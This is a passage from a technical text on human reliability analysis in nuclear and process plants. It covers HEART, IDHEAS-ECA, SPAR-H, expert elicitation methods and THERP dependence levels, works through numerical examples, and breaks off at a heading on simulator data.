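The operator fails about once in 30 alarms. The analyst chooses the two proportions entirely by judgement, as HEART has no table for them. An analyst who set the proportion for time at 0.4 would get a probability of 0.056. If liquid entered the tank at twice the rate, the operator would have only 5.5 minutes, and a proportion of 0.8 might be reasonable, which would give a probability of 0.1.

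The choice of task type can have an even larger effect. Another HEART category, a fairly simple task done rapidly or with scant attention, has a nominal probability of 0.09. Responding to an alarm also seems to fit this category, and applying the original two conditions then gives a probability of 1.0. Part of the increase comes from counting haste twice, once in the task description and again as a shortage of time.

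The multipliers came from Williams's reading of the human factors literature of the early 1980s. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked them against later research. They went through about 25,000 papers and other sources, looking for experiments with usable error counts, at least 10 participants per condition and a sample representative of the working population. They excluded studies that measured only reaction time. Only 180 papers met their criteria.

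Bell and Williams judged that 32 of the 38 conditions were fit for purpose. These include conditions for which they found no new evidence, so new evidence did not confirm all 32. They raised the multipliers for the other six, including high emotional stress (from 1.3 to 2) and inconsistent displays and procedures (from 1.2 to 3). The evidence for some conditions was very limited. For the effect of having more people present than a task needs, they found one new study, in which learner drivers were 1.29 times as likely to fail a driving test when another candidate was in the car.

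They also added multipliers of up to 4 for distraction and up to 2.4 for time of day, with performance best around 4 in the afternoon and worst around 3 in the morning. The full time-of-day multiplier would raise the tank operator's error probability from 0.033 to 0.08.

The review is useful because it shows which multipliers have experimental support. It was not independent, since Williams created the method and his company helped fund the work. The final step also depended on judgement, because Bell and Williams estimated a worst case for each condition by looking at how its results clustered.

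### How much credit to give an alarm response

Many process companies would use layer-of-protection analysis instead of calculating the 0.033. In this simplified method, engineers multiply the frequency of a dangerous event by the failure probability of each independent safeguard. They commonly assume a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. If a transfer threatens to overfill the tank once in 10 years, the alarm response reduces the expected frequency of overflow to once in 100 years.

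The value of 0.1 is a convention, rounded to a power of ten, and does not come from a count of missed alarms. It looks cautious beside the HEART result, but the two numbers cover different things. HEART's 0.033 is the probability that the operator fails when the alarm has sounded and the equipment works. The 0.1 in a layer-of-protection analysis normally covers the whole safeguard, from the level gauge to the valve. Suppose the gauge fails to trigger the alarm on 1 occasion in 50 and the valve fails to close on 1 in 100. The safeguard then fails with a probability of

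1 − (0.967 × 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.06.

This is still below 0.1, but by a smaller margin. At twice the flow, HEART gives 0.1 for the operator alone and the same calculation gives 0.13, so the standard credit would be too generous.

Companies therefore attach conditions to the credit. The operator must have a clear instruction and enough time to carry it out, and the alarm must not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem, such as a stuck level gauge. A plant that wants to claim a probability below 0.1 would normally need a full human reliability analysis, and HEART is quick enough for an engineer to do one for each important alarm.

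### IDHEAS-ECA: running out of time and getting it wrong

In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked their advisory committee on reactor safety to work with agency staff on the growing number of HRA methods and propose either a single method or guidance on when to use each. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) presents the resulting framework. The NRC built several methods on it, including IDHEAS-ECA, which is for assessing events and plant conditions.

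In IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst calculates separately the probability that the crew would run out of time, *P*t, and the probability that it would make a mistake even with enough time, *P*c. The crew succeeds only if it avoids both, so

HEP = 1 − (1 − *P*t)(1 − *P*c).

*P*t is the probability that the time the crew requires exceeds the time available, so it depends on how much crews vary in speed. Suppose a typical reactor crew needs 10 of the 30 minutes available after the cue, and crews' times follow a lognormal distribution. If 1 crew in 20 takes longer than 20 minutes, *P*t is about 0.005. If 1 in 20 takes longer than 25 minutes, *P*t is about 0.024, five times as high, even though the typical crew is no slower. SPAR-H would give the same time rating in both cases.

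For *P*c, the analyst considers five cognitive functions:

- detection, or noticing the relevant signals
- understanding what they mean
- deciding what to do
- executing the action
- coordinating with other teams.

A crew working entirely in the control room may not need the last of these, but it would matter if someone had to open a valve elsewhere in the plant on instructions by radio. Each function that the task requires has its own probability of failure. With values chosen for illustration, suppose these are 0.001 for detection, 0.005 for understanding, 0.01 for deciding and 0.004 for execution. The chance of at least one failure is

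*P*c = 1 − (0.999 × 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.996) = 0.02.

With a *P*t of 0.005, the probability for the whole event is 1 − (0.995 × 0.98) = 0.025. With a *P*t of 0.024, it is 0.044. The larger figure happens to match the SPAR-H result, but more than half of it comes from slow crews. Better training in diagnosis might help those crews, but tick boxes probably would not.

For each function, the analyst first rates how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. These three conditions determine a base probability. Other conditions, such as poor procedures, fatigue or noise, each have a weight that raises it. A weight of 2 doubles the base probability if no other weighted condition is present.

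The NRC compiled the evidence for these values in a companion project, IDHEAS-DATA. Its staff collected error rates from simulators, from operations in other industries and from laboratory experiments, and sorted them by cognitive function and working condition. The numbers are easier to trace than those in THERP because a reviewer can look up the studies behind a weight. IDHEAS At-Power, a related method for accidents that start while a reactor is producing power, uses the same theory of how people fail, but the NRC had a structured panel of experts estimate its probabilities.

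IDHEAS-ECA suits analysts who have good information about timing and want to know which part of a task is most likely to fail. It requires more information than SPAR-H. If the analyst has to guess how much crew times vary, *P*t will be no more accurate than that guess.

### When multiplying factors misleads

An analyst who uses a multiplier assumes that a condition has the same proportional effect whatever the task and other conditions. The experiments behind the multipliers can't establish this. Bell and Williams cite a study in which more anxious people made 2.2 times as many errors as less anxious people on a laboratory task. Researchers can measure such a ratio only if errors are fairly common. An analyst who applies it to a control room error with a probability of 0.001 assumes it also holds for an error that trained operators almost never make.

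Overlapping conditions make this worse because they can lead an analyst to count one cause several times. Whaley and colleagues warn against such double counting, and Bell and Swain remarked that some analysts might find one of their own calculations unreasonably pessimistic. They had doubled the probability of omitting a task outside the control room to account for stress, then doubled it again for the heat and discomfort of protective clothing, raising it from 0.01 to 0.04.

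SPAR-H's correction prevents probabilities above 1, but it can also lower the estimate when another adverse factor is added. Suppose a crew has little training (×10) and poor displays (×10). Only two factors are adverse, so the correction does not apply, and the diagnosis probability is 0.01 × 100 = 1. Now add high stress (×2). With three adverse factors the correction applies, and the probability falls to 0.67 solely because the formula has changed.

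Multiplying favourable factors can also produce extremely low probabilities. If a SPAR-H analyst gave every factor its best rating, the nominal error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis would fall to 1 in a million. Few people would believe that any crew was that reliable, and no simulator programme could run enough trials to check it. SPAR-H therefore sets a minimum of 1 in 100,000.

In IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst adds the effects instead. Each weight contributes only its excess over 1, so that

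function failure probability = base × [1 + (*w*₁ − 1) + (*w*₂ − 1) + …].

If three conditions have weights of 2, 2 and 5 and the base probability is 0.01, adding the effects gives 0.01 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 0.07. Plain multiplication gives 0.2, and the SPAR-H correction gives 0.17. NRC staff chose addition because, in most of the experiments they found with several conditions varied at once, the combined effect was closer to a sum than to a product. Addition could still understate the risk when one condition removes the protection against another. For example, a misleading gauge may do far more harm if the procedure does not make operators check a second instrument.

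The Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), which Erik Hollnagel published in 1998, has a basic version that avoids combining multipliers. The analyst rates nine conditions and uses the overall pattern to decide how much control people are likely to have over their work. Each degree of control has a range of error probabilities, from 0.000005 to 0.01 when people can plan ahead and from 0.1 to 1 when they are reacting almost at random. These ranges are too wide for most entries in a risk model, but they are useful for a first pass through a plant's tasks, when the analyst mainly needs to know which ones deserve a closer look.

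## Asking experts for error probabilities

When no table lists a similar task, the analyst can ask people who know the work how often the task would go wrong. One operator's informal answer is hard to check or repeat, so in a formal elicitation the analyst asks several people the same written questions under the same conditions and combines their answers by a stated rule. Offshore analysts also use expert judgement. In *Expert Judgment in Human Reliability Analysis*, Paltrinieri and Øien worked on guidelines for using it because adapting SPAR-H to the petroleum industry may require it.

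### Running an elicitation

Instructors are often the best people to ask about an accident such as a total loss of feedwater. They may have watched many crews deal with one in the simulator, while a licensed operator may never have faced one. Comer, Seaver and colleagues (1984), in *Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment*, chose instructors for this reason when they tested two elicitation techniques for the NRC. They recommend at least six experts for estimating probabilities directly and at least 10 to 12 for comparing tasks.

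The analyst then writes the questions in operators' language. In one question from the NRC test, a reactor's high-pressure cooling systems had failed. The crew could still cool the core at low pressure, but first had to start the depressurization system by hand, as the procedure directed. The instructors estimated how likely the operator was to fail to do so within 10 minutes. They also received a list of assumptions, for example that the operator had been in the job for at least six months. The person running the session did not improvise answers to questions about the tasks, because groups that heard different answers would have been judging different tasks.

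Before answering the real questions, the experts practise on examples. They learn that 0.01 means 1 chance in 100 and that they should think of all the operators who might face the task, not only good ones. Each expert then writes down a best estimate and a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the true value.

In many elicitations, the experts next explain their reasons to one another and revise their estimates. Discussion can reveal that two people imagined different situations, but it can also draw the group towards the most senior member's estimate, so the experts should make their first estimates beforehand. Comer and colleagues left out this step and had their instructors work independently throughout.

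The rule for combining the answers can change the result considerably. Suppose five instructors put the chance that a crew fails to start feed and bleed in time at 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The arithmetic mean is 0.029, and the last instructor's estimate accounts for more than two-thirds of it. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 0.01. Comer and colleagues discarded any estimate more than two standard deviations from the average on a logarithmic scale, then averaged the logarithms of the odds, which also gives 0.01 here. Discarding outliers protects the result from someone who misread the question, but it could also remove the only expert who noticed a trap in the procedure.

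### Comparing tasks in pairs

Many people find it easier to say which of two errors is more likely than to put a probability on either. In a paired comparison, experts make only that choice, for every pair of tasks in a set. The analyst works out the distance between two tasks from how much the experts disagree. If 15 out of 20 experts consider error A more likely than error B, the proportion is 0.75, which corresponds to a distance of 0.67 standard deviations on a normal curve. A task's position on the scale is the average of its distances from all the others.

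If all 20 experts choose A, the calculation gives an infinite distance, and the analyst has to substitute a finite one. Comer and colleagues therefore advise comparing only tasks with roughly similar probabilities. The analyst can also check each expert for circular choices, such as ranking error A above B, B above C, and C above A.

The scale puts the tasks in order but contains no probabilities. To convert scale positions into probabilities, the analyst needs at least two anchor tasks, whose error probabilities are available from another source. Analysts usually assume that the logarithm of the error probability changes linearly along the scale. In the NRC test, this assumption fitted better than a linear change in the probability itself. For one set of tasks, the correlation between scale positions and the instructors' direct estimates rose from 0.67 to 0.89 when the researchers took logarithms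 of the estimates.

### What the NRC test found

The 19 instructors had an average of 11 years' experience as instructors or operators. They judged 35 tasks at boiling-water reactors, of which 15 involved operating whole systems and 20 involved single components, displays or controls. Each instructor made all 295 comparisons, then estimated the 35 probabilities directly, with a 90 percent range for each. The comparisons came first so that the estimates would not influence the instructors' choices.

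| Measure | System tasks | Component tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among instructors, paired comparisons | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Agreement among instructors, direct estimates | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Correlation between the two techniques | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Correlation of direct estimates with the THERP handbook | not available | 0.68 |
| Correlation of paired comparisons with the THERP handbook | not available | 0.57 |

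The agreement figures measure how similarly the instructors ranked the tasks, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. A value of 0.39 among 19 people means that the correlation between pairs of rankings averaged about 0.36. All the figures were statistically significant, but that only rules out random ranking.

The two techniques agreed closely, as expected when the same people judge the same tasks on one occasion. The comparison with THERP is more informative. A correlation of 0.68 means that, with both on a logarithmic scale, the handbook values account for a little under half of the variation in the instructors' estimates. However, many handbook values also rest on judgement, so a disagreement does not show which source was wrong.

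The researchers also had error rates from simulator experiments for four of the component tasks. The instructors' combined estimates were close to the simulator rates for two of these tasks: 0.004 against 0.007 for one, and a match at 0.0005 for the other. For a third, the simulator rate was above the instructors' range. Four tasks are too few to establish accuracy, and Comer and colleagues acknowledged that they had no true error frequencies to validate the estimates against. They still recommended seriously considering expert judgement, because it was cheap and gave consistent results.

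The results depended heavily on the anchors. When the researchers calibrated the paired comparisons with two of the instructors' own direct estimates, the estimated error probability for one component task was 0.003. When they used THERP values for the same two anchor tasks, it was 0.03. With four anchors instead of two, the results were 0.006 and 0.007.

### The success likelihood index

A paired comparison gives a ranking without the reasons for it, so it cannot tell a plant what to improve. Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues (1984), in *SLIM-MAUD*, developed a method for the NRC that starts with the reasons. Experts choose the few performance shaping factors that matter most for a task. They give each a weight, *w*, for its importance and a rating, *r*, from 0 to 100 for how favourable it is in this situation. The success likelihood index (SLI) is the weighted sum:

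SLI = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

To set the weights, the experts imagine that every factor is as bad as it could credibly be, and choose the one whose improvement would help most. They give that factor a score of 100 and score the others relative to it. Embrey and colleagues give the example of an operator diagnosing the failure of an emergency feedwater pump. Control panel information scores 100, training 50, available time 30 and procedures 20. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10.

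Suppose the same weights apply to feed and bleed, and the experts rate the four factors at 60, 80, 40 and 40. Then

SLI = 0.50 × 60 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.10 × 40 = 60.

Analysts commonly convert the index to a probability with

log(HEP) = *a* × SLI + *b*,

using logarithms to base 10. Two anchor tasks determine *a* and *b*. If task A has an index of 20 and an error probability of 0.1, and task B has an index of 80 and an error probability of 0.001, then

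- −1 = 20*a* + *b*
- −3 = 80*a* + *b*.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *a* = −0.033, and so *b* = −0.33. For feed and bleed, log(HEP) is −2.33 and the error probability is 0.0046.

Now suppose one anchor is wrong by a factor of ten. The table shows the effect on feed and bleed, and on an easier task with an index of 95:

| Probability for A | Probability for B | Feed and bleed (SLI 60) | Easier task (SLI 95) |
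|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0046 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.0056 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0022 | 0.0006 |

Feed and bleed lies two-thirds of the way from A to B, so a tenfold error in B changes its probability by a factor of 10^(2/3), or 4.6. The easier task lies outside the anchors, and the same error changes its probability by a factor of 18. Analysts should therefore choose anchors on either side of the tasks they want to estimate. This is difficult for very reliable tasks, because few of them have known error rates. Even an anchor probability calculated from counted errors can be imprecise. If operators missed 3 of 600 tank alarms, the 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of a miss runs from about 0.001 to 0.015.

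The estimate also depends on the form of the equation. Embrey and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability of success rather than error. With the original anchors and the same index of 60, this gives an error probability of 0.035 for feed and bleed, more than seven times as high as with the logarithm of error. They justified the logarithm mainly by experience, including an earlier study of maintenance tasks, rather than by a theory of how people fail.

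The index is useful for comparing improvements. If better displays raised the rating for information from 60 to 80, the index would rise to 70 and the estimate would fall from 0.0046 to 0.0022. However, this 20-point improvement would roughly halve the estimate whatever the other ratings were, because a weighted sum on a logarithmic scale is equivalent to a set of multipliers. The method therefore has the same weakness as HEART when conditions interact. It can also count overlapping factors twice. MAUD, the computer program that guides experts through the method, detects factors whose ratings rise and fall together and gives the experts the option of merging them.

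### Judging the conditions that mislead a crew

An expert asked about "loss of all feedwater" will probably picture the version that crews practise. In ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), which the NRC developed in the 1990s, a panel looks for the versions that crews do not expect. The method assumes that serious errors mostly occur in an "error-forcing context", where unusual plant conditions combine with a weakness in training, procedures or displays to make the wrong action seem right.

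The panel usually includes operators, instructors and risk analysts. They first describe the accident as a crew would expect it to unfold, then ask how a real one could differ and which habits or rules of thumb would then mislead the crew. In the feedwater example, a pump might restart but deliver too little water while a faulty gauge shows the steam generators filling. The panel judges how often each context would arise and how often crews would fail in it. The total is

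P(failure) = sum of P(context) × P(failure in that context).

Suppose the misleading context arises in 1 in 50 total losses of feedwater, and the panel thinks half of all crews would then fail to start feed and bleed in time. In the other cases, the failure probability is 0.01. The total failure probability is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.02, and about half of it comes from the rare misleading context.

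ATHEANA links words to probabilities to help the panel. Failure is "likely" at about 0.5, "infrequent" at 0.1, "unlikely" at 0.01 and "extremely unlikely" at 0.001. Experts find it easier to discuss whether half of all crews would be misled than whether 3 in 1,000 would. Equipment records may also supply part of the probability of the context, such as how often a gauge sticks. But searching for contexts takes a lot of time, and the total leaves out any that the panel fails to imagine.

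### Biases and remedies

People are often too sure of their estimates. In the NRC test, one instructor's 90 percent range for a system task ended at 5 in 10 million, while another's began at 0.07. Unless the two instructors understood the task differently, at least one of these ranges must have been far off. The combined estimate was 0.0001, with 95 percent confidence limits of 0.00002 and 0.0009. Those limits describe how much the result might vary if similar groups answered again, so they would not reveal an error that all the groups shared.

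Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number a person sees or thinks of. It is separate from the anchor tasks used in calibration. A panel that begins with a THERP value may end near it even if the value does not suit the task. Comer and colleagues extended their answer scale to 1 in 10 million so that its lower end would not constrain the instructors, but they tried only one scale and so could not measure the scale's influence. They also suspected that some instructors had set their ranges by moving up and down from the best estimate by a fixed factor, because for many tasks the top of the combined range was 50 to 100 times the bottom. They suggested asking for the range before the best estimate, or asking about the worst conditions on a separate occasion.

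Experience gives people little feel for very small probabilities. For the component task that the instructors ranked as least likely to go wrong, their combined direct estimate was 0.000002, one-fiftieth of the THERP value. That is one failure in 500,000 attempts, which is more attempts than any instructor has watched. Instructors who ranked this task relatively high in the comparisons tended to rank it relatively low in their direct estimates. An analyst can reduce the problem by dividing a rare failure into more common parts, as ATHEANA does, or by setting a minimum probability.

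One remedy for overconfidence is to weight experts by their performance on questions whose answers the analyst knows but they do not, a method associated with the mathematician Roger Cooke. Each expert answers with ranges. If a well-calibrated expert gives ten 90 percent ranges, about nine should contain the true value, and the chance that four or fewer do is only about 1 in 7,000. An expert with a score that low would therefore receive almost no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges receive more weight. Suitable questions are hard to find in HRA because few error rates are known, and most of those are for common errors. An expert who judges common errors well may still judge rare ones poorly.

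Another remedy is to structure the discussion so that the experts see one another's estimates and reasons without names, revise their own in private, and leave the averaging to the analyst. This limits the influence of rank, but it does not help if everyone has learned the same mistaken belief. All 19 instructors in the NRC test worked for one training company, General Physics, which also employed two of the four researchers. If the errors in their estimates had a correlation of 0.5, averaging all 19 would be only as accurate as averaging about two independent experts. Such a panel would gain more from adding one person trained elsewhere than from adding several more people from the same company.

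## Allowing for linked errors and for recovery

Tables, formulas and expert panels usually give the probability of one human failure at a time. Many accidents in a risk model require two or three, and a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again. If the crew has misunderstood what is happening to the plant, that will probably affect its next decision too. This rise in probability is called dependence. Swain and Guttmann, in the 1980 draft handbook from Sandia National Laboratories, described it as "the rule rather than the exception".

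Suppose a backup feedwater pump does not start automatically, and the crew has a 0.01 probability of failing to start it by hand. If the crew fails, it must recognise that it needs feed and bleed. On THERP's diagnosis curve, the probability of not recognising this within 25 minutes is about 0.003. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.00003. But if the crew left the pump alone because it believed feedwater was flowing, it would see no need for feed and bleed either. The probability of both failures could then be close to 0.01, more than 300 times as high.

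The gap between estimates that treat errors as independent and those that treat them as linked widens with each further failure. Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues (2014), in *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process*, give an example of three failures with separate probabilities of 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.01. If the failures are independent, the probability of all three is 1 in 100 million. If the earlier errors raise the second and third probabilities to 0.5 and 0.06, it is 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 times as high.

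A product that is too low can also remove an accident from the analysis. To keep the calculation manageable, risk software discards combinations of failures below a chosen frequency, so it may discard a combination before anyone has considered dependence. Grobbelaar and colleagues therefore first set the probability of every operator failure after the initiating event to 1, or as high as the computer can handle, and list the combinations that appear. A model with 89 human failure events produced 1,292 combinations, and one with 160 produced more than 24,000, even with the probabilities set at 0.1.

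### THERP's five levels

Hamza's 2024 thesis, *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, traces the idea to the Reactor Safety Study, which called it "coupling". THERP developed it into five levels, which many later methods adopted. In the table, *N* is the probability of the second failure on its own. The last column assumes a probability of 0.01 for the first failure.

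| Dependence | Probability of second failure after the first | With *N* = 0.003 | Both failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.003 | 0.00003 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) ÷ 20 | 0.053 | 0.0005 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + *N*) ÷ 2 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

All five formulas have the same form:

P(second failure after the first) = *d* + (1 − *d*) × *N*,

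where *d*, the degree of dependence, is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read this is that the first error makes the second certain on a fraction *d* of occasions and has no effect on the rest.

When *N* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *d*. If better procedures cut *N* from 0.003 to 0.0003, the result under low dependence is still 0.05. Moving from zero to low dependence multiplies the original estimate of 0.003 by 18, and THERP has no level in between. Herberger and Boring criticised THERP in 2016 because its levels do not cover the range of possible dependence consistently.

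Yang and Park (2026) say in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the values of *d* also lack a documented basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

### Choosing a level

SPAR-H uses the same five levels. The analyst chooses one by considering whether the two tasks share a crew and a location, whether they are close together in time, and whether the crew receives a new cue before the second task. A different crew may take a fresh view, and a new alarm may make the original crew think again. According to the NRC's handbook for its risk analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a gap of 10 minutes may make no difference, but a change of shift may make a large one.

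The handbook also warns against assuming that two failures are dependent merely because they appear in the same accident. The analyst should be able to describe a mistaken belief that would persist from one task to the next and explain why nothing would correct it. Such a belief could persist because feedback is misleading or because the accident resembles an event the crew has often practised.

In the feedwater example, the same crew performs both tasks in the same room within half an hour, which suggests high dependence. However, the falling water level in the steam generators is a new and prominent cue, so another analyst might reasonably choose moderate dependence. The probability of both failures would then be 0.0015 instead of 0.005. If the water-level gauge were faulty, there would be no case for choosing moderate dependence.

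The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-DEP, starts with similar questions about shared systems, timing, people, locations and procedures. In its detailed form, which the NRC based on behavioural and cognitive science, the analyst then works out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second, for example by leaving the crew less time. In the earlier IDHEAS-ECA example, a typical crew needed 10 of the 30 minutes available, and 1 crew in 20 needed more than 20. If the crew spends the first 10 minutes failing to start a pump, only 20 remain, and the chance of running out of time rises from 0.005 to 0.05. The analyst can check this figure against crew times, whereas nobody can directly observe a "moderate" level of dependence.

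### Recovery by people, alarms and procedures

Crews also catch many of their own errors. If an error has probability *p* and recovery fails with probability *r*, the probability of an uncorrected error is *p* × *r*. The estimate of *r* must also allow for dependence, because whatever caused the error may also keep the crew from noticing it.

Suppose an operator selects the wrong valve switch with a probability of 0.006, and a supervisor checking the selection normally misses 1 mistake in 10. If their errors were independent, the probability of an uncorrected error would be 0.0006. But the supervisor may trust an experienced colleague or misread the same confusing label. With high dependence, the supervisor's chance of missing the mistake rises to (1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.55, so the supervisor catches fewer than half of the errors, and the probability of an uncorrected error rises to 0.0033.

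A later alarm can help if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose the tank has a second alarm at a higher level, which sounds when 5 of the operator's 13 minutes remain. The HEART estimate for missing a single alarm was 0.033. If the probability of missing the second alarm on its own is 0.1, low dependence raises it to 0.145, and the probability of missing both is 0.005. An operator who dismissed the first alarm as false may well dismiss the second. A stuck gauge could also silence both alarms.

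A later step in a procedure can expose an omission. For example, the reactor crew may have to start the injection pumps and then check that water is flowing. If they skip the first step, the check will show zero flow. But a crew that never begins the feed-and-bleed procedure will not reach that check.

Analysts can easily count recovery twice, because many error probabilities already include it. THERP's diagnosis curve describes the whole crew, so an analyst who reduces its value because the supervisor might notice the problem counts the supervisor twice. An analyst also counts recovery twice by giving a crew a favourable SPAR-H rating for cross-checking its work and then adding a separate recovery by a colleague.

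Some recovery values are conventions. Analysts generally multiply the failure probability by 0.1 if an emergency response team or extra crew members can help, according to *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026). These people need time to arrive, so the method allows this reduction only when more than an hour is available, which rules it out for the reactor crew with 30 minutes left.

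### Minimum values for several failures together

Even when an analyst finds little dependence between several failures, multiplying their probabilities can give an extremely low result. The NRC's 2005 guide therefore suggests that the combined probability of all human failures in one accident sequence should not fall below about 0.00001 without justification. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, quote the guide's reason, which is that analysts can rarely rule out causes that their methods omit, such as an operator's heart attack. They also cite a review of 35 operating events, most of which involved 6 to 12 small failures that mattered only in combination.

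Suppose an accident requires three operator failures with separate probabilities of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.01. If they are independent, the product is 0.0000003, and the minimum raises it 33 times. Assigning low dependence to the second and third failures would give almost exactly the same result as the minimum:

0.003 × 0.0595 × 0.0595 = 0.00001.

Guidance differs on when a lower value is acceptable. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American power industry's research body, suggests 0.00001 for low dependence and 0.000001 for very low dependence, with no minimum for failures that meet its criteria for independence. The NRC handbook also permits values below 0.00001 if the analyst has good reason to assume little or no dependence. An analyst judging how serious a plant's safety deficiency is must consult a specialist before using such a value, about questions such as whether a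 new shift would have taken over or whether an intervening success would have made the crew reconsider.

Presley and colleagues object that neither 0.00001 nor 0.000001 has a particular technical basis. Analysts have used both values before, and both happen to match common thresholds for decisions about risk. The original minimum may have been meant only to prompt a second look at low results, but many analysts have treated it as an absolute limit.

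Applying the limit everywhere can also inflate the total risk. Suppose two combinations of failures follow the same initiating event and each receives the minimum of 0.00001, so the model adds them to get 0.00002. If a single heart attack would cause both combinations, the correct total is 0.00001. The minimum can also give the same probability to an accident with two chances of recovery and one with five, which hides the difference from the people who plan operator training.

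Presley and colleagues recommend leaving the minimum out of the main model and recalculating the risk with it as a test. If the higher result could change a decision, analysts examine the accidents that raised it in detail. This keeps an arbitrary number from distorting the ranking of accidents. But the main result then relies on the original dependence analysis, and Presley and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of such analyses varies widely.

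### Attempts to replace the levels

EPRI's new method, published in 2025, represents a shared cause of failure as a separate event in the risk model. Thornsbury and colleagues illustrate it with seven operator failures that could damage the seals of the reactor coolant pumps. A crew preoccupied with another problem might neglect the seals, so the analyst adds one event for that neglect, which can cause any of the seven failures. The method also represents the minimum value as one event, shared by almost all operator failures after the initiating event, so that the model can count a cause such as a heart attack only once.

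Analysts still set the probability of the shared event largely by convention. Thornsbury and colleagues start from EPRI's older value of 0.00001 for low dependence, raise it to 0.00005 to allow for uncertainty, and multiply by 10 because extra staff would not arrive within an hour, which gives 0.0005. Their alternative uses the lowest probability of a thinking error among the seven failures and gives 0.00014. In April 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws but asked for better documentation of the technical basis for grouping failures.

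Korean researchers have replaced the levels with an equation. It belongs to EMBRACE, a method that the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute built on simulator records. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis*, give the probability of failure B after failure A as

HEP(B after A) = [TRI + (PTS + CRD) × RF] × CS + HEP(B) × ACE.

The six new terms are:

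- **TRI (temporal resource insufficiency):** the probability that A uses up the time needed for B.
- **PTS (procedure transition similarity):** how closely the crew's routes through the procedures match in the two events. A crew may fail to notice where similar routes diverge.
- **CRD (cue recognition dependency):** 0.5 if B has the same cue as A and no new signal appears, and otherwise 0.
- **RF (recovery factor):** a reduction when B leaves enough extra time for the crew to recheck the situation.
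- **CS (crew sameness):** 1 if the same crew handles both events on the same shift, and otherwise 0.
- **ACE (additional contextual effect):** a multiplier used when A makes B more stressful or complex.

With values chosen for illustration, suppose the reactor crew has a TRI of 0.05, a PTS of 0.1, an RF of 0.5 and an ACE of 2. The water level provides a new cue, so CRD is 0. If HEP(B) is 0.003, then

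HEP(B after A) = [0.05 + (0.1 + 0) × 0.5] × 1 + 0.003 × 2 = 0.106.

This result lies between THERP's low and moderate levels. Without a new cue, it would be 0.356, and with a different crew it would be 0.006. The equation makes the reasons for an estimate easier to see and avoids the large steps between levels. But the 0.5 for a shared cue is still a fixed value, the same as THERP's *d* for high dependence. The terms can also total more than 1, for example when TRI is 0.6, CRD is 0.5 and there is no time to recheck. Kim and colleagues tested how easily analysts could use the accompanying software, not whether the equation predicts crews' failures.

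Yang and Park tried to estimate *d* from observed errors. They used student operators on a simplified reactor simulator, because professionals rarely made mistakes on it, and analysed one scenario, raising reactor power from 2 to 50 percent. If *w* students fail an earlier action and *m* of them also fail a later one, then

*d* = (*m* − *wN*) ÷ [*w*(1 − *N*)].

In one pair of actions, 5 of 15 students failed the earlier action, and 1 of those 5 also failed the later one. Yang and Park set *N* at 0.001, SPAR-H's nominal probability for an action, which gives a *d* of 0.20. One more failure among the five would have doubled this estimate. In another pair, only one student failed the earlier action, and that student also failed the later one, so the estimated dependence was complete. Across the eight pairs they give as examples, *d* ranges from 0.20 to 1.

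They then used regression to test whether six features of each pair were associated with *d*. Four were statistically significant:

| Difference between the two actions | Change in *d* |
|---|---|
| Different area of the display | −0.26 |
| Different type of task | −0.40 |
| Different type of error | −0.22 |
| Different mental activity | +0.28 |

A different procedure page or a different type of component had no significant effect. The increase for different mental activities is surprising, but Yang and Park suggest that such pairs may be consecutive parts of one task, such as a diagnosis followed by the action it calls for. The six features together accounted for 36.5 percent of the variation in *d*. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and do not report how many pairs went into the regression.

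The assumed value of *N* is a more serious problem. A 0.1 percent probability of failing the later action looks far too low, given that students in the example pairs failed the earlier action in 6 to 33 percent of trials. If students often fail the later action for reasons unrelated to the earlier failure, such as inexperience, the formula will overestimate dependence. Comparing students who failed the earlier action with those who succeeded would help separate the two explanations. In the pair with 15 students, 10 got the earlier action right. If 2 of those 10 then failed the later action, the failure rate would be 20 percent in both groups, and the pair would provide no evidence of dependence.

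## Counting errors in simulator training and experiments

Event reports seldom record the tasks that people get right, so the NRC could not calculate error rates from HERA, its scheme for coding those reports. *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (Chang and Franklin, 2018) reports that HERA's coders completed about one event a month. They had documented about 20 events when the scheme ended in 2011, all involving significant human performance problems. By then the NRC had turned to simulator training for data.

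### From a session to a data point

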